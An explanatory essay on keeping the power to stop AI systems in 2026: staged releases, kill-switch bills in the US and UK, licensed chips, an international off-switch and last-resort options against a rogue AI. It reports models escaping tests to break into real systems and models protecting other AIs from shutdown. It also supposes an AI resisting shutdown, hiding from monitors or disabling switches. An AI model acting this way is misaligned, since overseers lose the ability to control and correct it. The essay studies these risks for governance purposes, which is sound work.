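On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. (A few days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw it briefly.) Anthropic kept this division in November, when it released one underlying model as Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

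Staged deployment is a sensible way to keep dangerous abilities from malicious users while giving defenders a head start. It protects much less against a misaligned model, which can do harm even when its customers are trustworthy. Mythos 5 was one of the models that broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and no restriction on its customers would have prevented that.

Anthropic's rules on when to stop have also become looser. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, the company committed to pausing training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and put more weight on published risk reports. According to The Next Web, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report in August 2026 to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long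 as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that those safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause.

That confidence now looks somewhat premature. Within about a month, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless in the incidents it had first described as closer to an operational failure. A company can weigh the evidence more carefully with a risk report than with a fixed threshold, but if it wants to continue, it can also find a reason to more easily.

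### Thirteen weeks

While a developer moves slowly through the stages, somebody else may release a similar model without staging it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best public closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. That gap is long enough for four three-week stages, with about a week to spare.

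The time could easily be shorter. The 93 days include the 29 since Kimi's weights became public, so the gap at its release was only 64 days, enough for three such stages. Other open models took longer to catch up, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different measure and estimates the usual gap at about four months.

Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The 13 weeks therefore don't include time spent on internal stages. But if rivals progress independently, each extra week a developer spends on internal stages shortens the gap between its release and theirs by a week. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. If they delayed a release by the full 25 days, they would use up more than a quarter of a 93-day lead, or 39%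 of a 64-day one.

The gap also limits how much defenders can do with a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which people can use AI to fix weaknesses before powerful hacking abilities become widely available. If organisations with early access fixed 10% of their remaining flaws each week, they would have fixed about 75% after 13 weeks but only 61% after nine.

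OpenAI's rules let it respond to this pressure by relaxing its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from suddenly abandoning its safeguards, but two companies can still both become laxer over time even if each stays slightly stricter than the other's last position.

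Developers still have some reason to stage deployment when they face competition. Once an open model can do the same things, a developer can no longer keep those abilities out of public hands by waiting. But it still needs to learn whether its own newest model can be stopped without resisting, and it can't learn that from a rival's release. The release does change how much the developer loses by taking the time to find out.

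### Models that staff doubt they can release

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

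The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not describe the tests, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were. But neither company dismissed the problem in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

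One proposal under debate would keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. This would protect the public from misuse, and a company could still sell some of what its models produce. But it would prolong the stage when a misaligned AI has the most access to its own code and its successors' training, and when the fewest outsiders can see what it does. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the staff are right that nobody can yet control these models in tests, withholding release comes too late, and the companies would have to halt training or internal use instead.

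## Keeping the power and the will to stop an AI

If nobody can yet control the strongest unreleased models, somebody must be able and willing to order a halt. Overseers can lose that power or will even if no AI attacks them. A developer may publish a model it can never recall, or a country may rely on one so heavily that no minister dares to switch it off.

### What "off" can mean

People who talk about switching AI off may mean very different things:

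| What stops | Who can do it today | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| One process, such as a single agent | Whoever runs it | Anything it has already started elsewhere |
| A company's service | The company, the owner of the machines, or a government that can give either of them orders | Copies held by other people, and perhaps the company's internal use |
| Every copy of a model | The developer, if the weights have never left its control, and otherwise nobody | Any copy that overseers don't know about |
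| All large-scale AI computing | Nobody, unless many governments and companies act together | Small or hidden computers |

Stopping a single process is routine. Companies have systems for halting their own jobs, and they sell such systems to others. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials the agents need.

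Stopping a service is harder when it is spread over several companies and countries. A-Team Insight points out that a domestic shutdown order may reach only one part of the system while the model or its backup runs elsewhere. Authorities who don't know which services depend on which machines may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling many unrelated services.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A copy works as well as the original and can run without contacting the developer. If 100,000 people download a model and 99.9% delete it when the developer asks, 100 copies remain, and their owners can make more. A ban would discourage businesses from using the model openly, but overseers still wouldn't know where those copies are. Stolen weights create the same problem, starting from a single copy.

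A copy still needs a computer to run on, and the largest models need expensive ones, so most proposals for stopping published models concern chips. But RTL Today quotes Thierry Poibeau, of the French research agency CNRS, as saying that no single person controls AI as a whole. Shutting down all large-scale AI computing would therefore require owners and governments with very different interests to agree.

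### How a stop becomes too costly to order

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could lose control of AI without any sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Countries that live on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens because they can do without their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AIs take over more of these roles, people will lose the leverage that kept these institutions serving them.

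The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against limits on it, and governments that rely on those companies for revenue and defence have a reason to listen. This can happen without any AI planning it or disobeying anyone. For example, an employer may replace its staff with AI just to keep up with a competitor that has already done so.

Dependence on an AI makes shutting it down more expensive long before people lose all influence. Suppose ignoring a real danger would cause $50 billion of damage, and a shutdown costs $1 billion. Overseers who weigh only these sums should order the shutdown once they think the danger is more than 2% likely to be real. If businesses and hospitals come to rely on the AI and a shutdown costs $16 billion, the threshold rises to 32%. If the overseers' initial estimate is 1% and doubles every hour as evidence comes in, they would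 reach the lower threshold after one hour and the higher one after five. Dependence would therefore give the AI four more hours, even if it had become no faster or more cunning.

An AI can also make people reluctant to stop it. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned this. A model that acted to keep itself running could do much more to discourage a shutdown, especially if officials were using it to draft the advice on whether to shut it down.

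Unclear authority causes further delay. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies that haven't decided in advance how to respond have "no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Those with the authority must also take the danger seriously. President Trump has called fears that AI could end humanity a hoax, and Scribner quotes him saying that people will "always have something to stop them". An official who believes both has little reason to prepare.

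A common reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that aligned AIs would warn people about the problem and help them solve it. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit regards this reply as a way of putting the problem off. The reply has some merit, since people with honest and capable advisers should notice the danger sooner. But a government that needs AI to run its tax system might believe the warning and still decide that acting on it would be too disruptive. The reply also depends on the advisers being aligned, which overseers can't yet check.

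Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, RTL Today reports. Liability can make a company pay for damage that a court traces to its product. It does much less to limit growing dependence on AI, which breaks no law and gives nobody an obvious reason to sue.

Overseers can reduce dependence on the AI by keeping alternatives in working order. If hospitals and businesses practised switching to older software, and this cut the cost of the shutdown from $16 billion to $2 billion, the threshold in the example would fall from 32% to 4%. The overseers would then act after two hours instead of five.

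### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The department had concluded that their safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. It let both models return on 1 July.

This shows that a government can halt a company's service at short notice if the company is within its reach and doesn't resist. But it was an easy case, because customers had only three days to start relying on Fable 5. The government was worried about what people might do with the models, so nobody had to stop an AI that was trying to keep running. An order to withdraw a product also doesn't necessarily end its use inside the company.

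Customers abroad had no say in the decision. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a briefing for British businesses, says that the order cut the UK off "without any warning". Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, objects that Washington had to improvise with a trade tool not designed for AI emergencies. It defined no risk thresholds and gave officials no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

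### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their alternative, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup.

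The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would have to report any of the following incidents within 15 days of learning about it:

- An AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
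- An AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage.
- An AI hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- An AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

If the department determines that such an incident has happened, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it has obeyed the order, and the department must then verify this. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court. A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, which is essential because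 an AI could otherwise keep running while the request was pending.

The list of incidents is well suited to protecting the first move because three of the four kinds need not involve any harm. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the power as a response to AI that can cause catastrophic harm, but the list would let the department act when a model first evades its monitors.

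The exclusions are harder to defend. An incident doesn't count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", yet the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) presents the bill as following that attack, but the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The sponsors may not have had such a case in mind.

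It makes sense to exclude misbehaviour that stays inside a test, because tests are meant to provoke it, but the exclusion should end when an agent gets out of the test. Under the bill, the department can revise which companies and systems the law covers but not what counts as an incident, so Congress would probably have to make this change itself.

The revenue rule leaves another gap. If it applies to each model separately, a new model isn't covered when overseers know least about it, because it has no sales from the previous year. The law may also not cover a company that gives away its model's weights, and a shutdown order couldn't stop other people's copies anyway.

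Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine is more than 14 times its daily revenue from the system. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system, or $20 million a day, would lose more revenue by obeying than it could lose in fines. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, though that would take time.

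At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which should help if he has to reintroduce it. Not everyone in the industry opposes the idea. In September, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark suggested that kill switches might have to be mandatory.

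### Why Britain said no

British MPs had proposed a similar power in May 2026. The text, published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, put forward a version in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

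The exercises are perhaps the best part of the plan, because an untested switch may not work and staff who have practised a shutdown know what it will disrupt. Advance notice is more of a problem. It protects businesses, but a capable AI with access to its operator's messages would receive it too.

The UK government rejected the idea on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is a weak reply to the amendment, which concerned data centres that British ministers could order to close, although it is true of AI as a whole and of models running in other countries. Closing those data centres would not stop a worldwide attack, but it could stop the part that ran on British machines.

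A better argument is that Britain depends on other countries for AI. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. She cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union.

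This is much the same process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The government needs the models, so it hesitates to take a power that might annoy the companies supplying them. But the June order showed that going without the power doesn't secure the supply. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology, because somebody else may control the switch.

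The government has since moved towards more oversight. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says that an amendment the government tabled on 19 October would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith, who opposes the way the government introduced the clause, says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise those that refuse. The clause could help Britain detect a danger sooner, but it does much less to help the country stop one.

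### Abuse, false alarms and attackers

A government that can shut down a dangerous AI can also shut down one it dislikes. The American bill would require officials to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend a shutdown order in court if challenged, so Charles (2026) overstates the risk in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by warning that they could act "on a whim". But the bill's breadth, which helps officials act early, also makes the power easier to abuse. Almost any serious error could look like an AI pursuing an unintended goal, and officials could use one to threaten a company over something unrelated, such as the political opinions in its model's output.

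Who has to agree to an order affects both abuse and honest mistakes. Suppose three officials judge an alarm independently. Each has an 80% chance of recognising a real emergency in time and a 5% chance of wrongly ordering a stop when there is none:

| Who must agree | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of stopping in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99% | 14% |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% |
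| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three officials to agree prevents nearly all mistaken shutdowns, but also almost half of the necessary ones. Requiring only two to agree seems a good compromise here, though officials who read the same briefing will tend to make the same mistake. The American bill is closer to letting one person decide, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult two others but doesn't need their consent.

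The rule should also depend on how disruptive a stop would be. One official could reasonably be allowed to pause a model for six hours, while extending the pause or shutting the model down for good would require more people. This would stop a fast-moving AI without giving one person lasting power over a company.

A central switch is also an attractive target. An attacker who seized it could shut down every hospital and business that relied on the model, perhaps while demanding a ransom. A misaligned AI might disable it, or set off so many false alarms that officials stopped using it. Overseers can protect the switch with signed orders and several keys held in different places, but each safeguard adds a step that can go wrong in a real emergency.

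### Chips that need permission to run

An order to shut down an AI works only if someone obeys it. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed building part of the control into the hardware. Each AI chip would need an operating licence, a digitally signed message with an expiry date. A protected part of the chip would check the signature and prevent the chip from running normally once the licence had expired. The licensing authority could therefore stop a chip by not renewing its licence.

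A licensed chip has one large advantage over an ordinary off switch, which an AI might defeat by blocking the shutdown message. Blocking messages to a licensed chip only brings its shutdown closer, because the chip needs new licences to keep running. To prevent the shutdown, the AI would have to forge a licence, steal the authority's signing key or alter the chip.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a stop takes effect. If licences last 30 days and expire at different times, refusing to renew them would stop half the chips in about 15 days and the rest by day 30. Mark Nitzberg, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each chip should need a fresh signal every minute. That would be fast enough for most emergencies, but a fault that kept the authority from sending signals for two minutes would shut down every chip. A one-hour licence is a possible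 compromise. The last stage of the Hugging Face attack took 86 minutes, so a one-hour licence would have left at least 26 minutes to notice the danger and decide to act.

Scribner reports that versions of the technology already exist but, according to CNAS, would need hardening against determined attempts to get around them. That is difficult because the owner has the chip and can take it apart. Countries with access to cutting-edge chips would also have to coordinate so that every such chip had the mechanism. If one manufacturer left it out, customers who didn't want a foreign authority to control their computers could buy from that manufacturer.

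The chips already in use are another problem. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has a lock. After three years only an eighth of the stock would be unlocked, but if the old chips all still worked, there would be as many unlocked chips as when the rule began. A licence could therefore prevent the largest training runs within a few years and still leave plenty of computers able to run a stolen model.

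### An international off-switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, make a much broader proposal. They call for an "off switch" made up of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use around the world. They want governments to use it to halt frontier development, but governments could also build it without agreeing to a halt. That is politically useful because a government that doubts the danger may still be willing to build the off switch as a precaution.

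Such a switch needs several things that don't exist yet. Governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are, bring most of them into monitored data centres, and let foreign inspectors check how the chips are used. They would also have to agree in advance on who can order a stop and what happens to a country that refuses. MIRI researchers later published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023.

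That limit is low because even a small cluster could run a dangerous model. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and inspectors find 99% of them. The other 100,000 might be too few and too scattered to train a new frontier model, but if one copy of a dangerous model needs 16 chips, they could run 6,250 copies. The limit would also have to fall over time. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then three years from now 16 chips will do what takes 128 today.

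Cooperation is the hardest requirement. If ten countries have large data centres and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying a stop order promptly, the chance that all ten obey is only 35%. A country might refuse because it thinks the alarm is false, or because it suspects its rivals of secretly continuing. Inspections would ease this suspicion, but governments would least want inspectors in their military data centres.

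The plan would probably take years to carry out, but even a partial off-switch would be worth having. If just the United States and China could stop their largest data centres together, they could halt most of the work on more powerful models, even if smaller data centres kept running. A partial off-switch would do much less against an AI that had already spread.

### If overseers are too late

Michael Vermeer examined that last case for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered an AI that has already spread around the world and asked whether people could still stop it with electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, or other AIs built to fight it. All of these could do great harm, and none would be sure to work.

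A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. When the United States exploded a weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A weapon at that height has a direct line to only about 3% of the Earth's surface. Land makes up 29%, so covering all of it would require at least ten weapons even with perfect placement, and realistically several times as many.

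The pulse would also damage the electricity, water and hospital systems that people need to survive, while shielded or unplugged computers might escape damage. Any country that detected the launches might think it was under nuclear attack. Governments seem unlikely to agree to this until they are sure that the alternative is worse, and by then it would probably be too late.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage. Governments have done it within their own borders. Egypt's government did so for five days in 2011 by ordering providers to disconnect. But the global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned and run networks. Shutting it down would interrupt payments, deliveries, emergency services and much of the communication overseers would need to coordinate their response.

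It also wouldn't delete copies of the AI, which could keep running on the machines they had reached and start spreading again when the connections returned. People would have to clean those machines before restoring the connections, and missing one copy might be enough to undo their work. If the AI had reached a million computers and technicians could check 10,000 a day, checking them all would take 100 days.

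The remaining option is to send other AIs after the rogue one. Some could compete with it for computing power, while "hunter/killer" agents tracked down its copies and disrupted them. This would do less immediate damage than the other two options and could work as fast as the rogue AI. But the hunters would have to be at least nearly as capable as their target, and they would need permission to break into other people's computers. Overseers would also have to trust them not to side with the rogue AI, and some current models have already acted to protect other AIs from shutdown. Because the hunters would spread from machine to machine, their makers would need a reliable way to switch them off afterwards.
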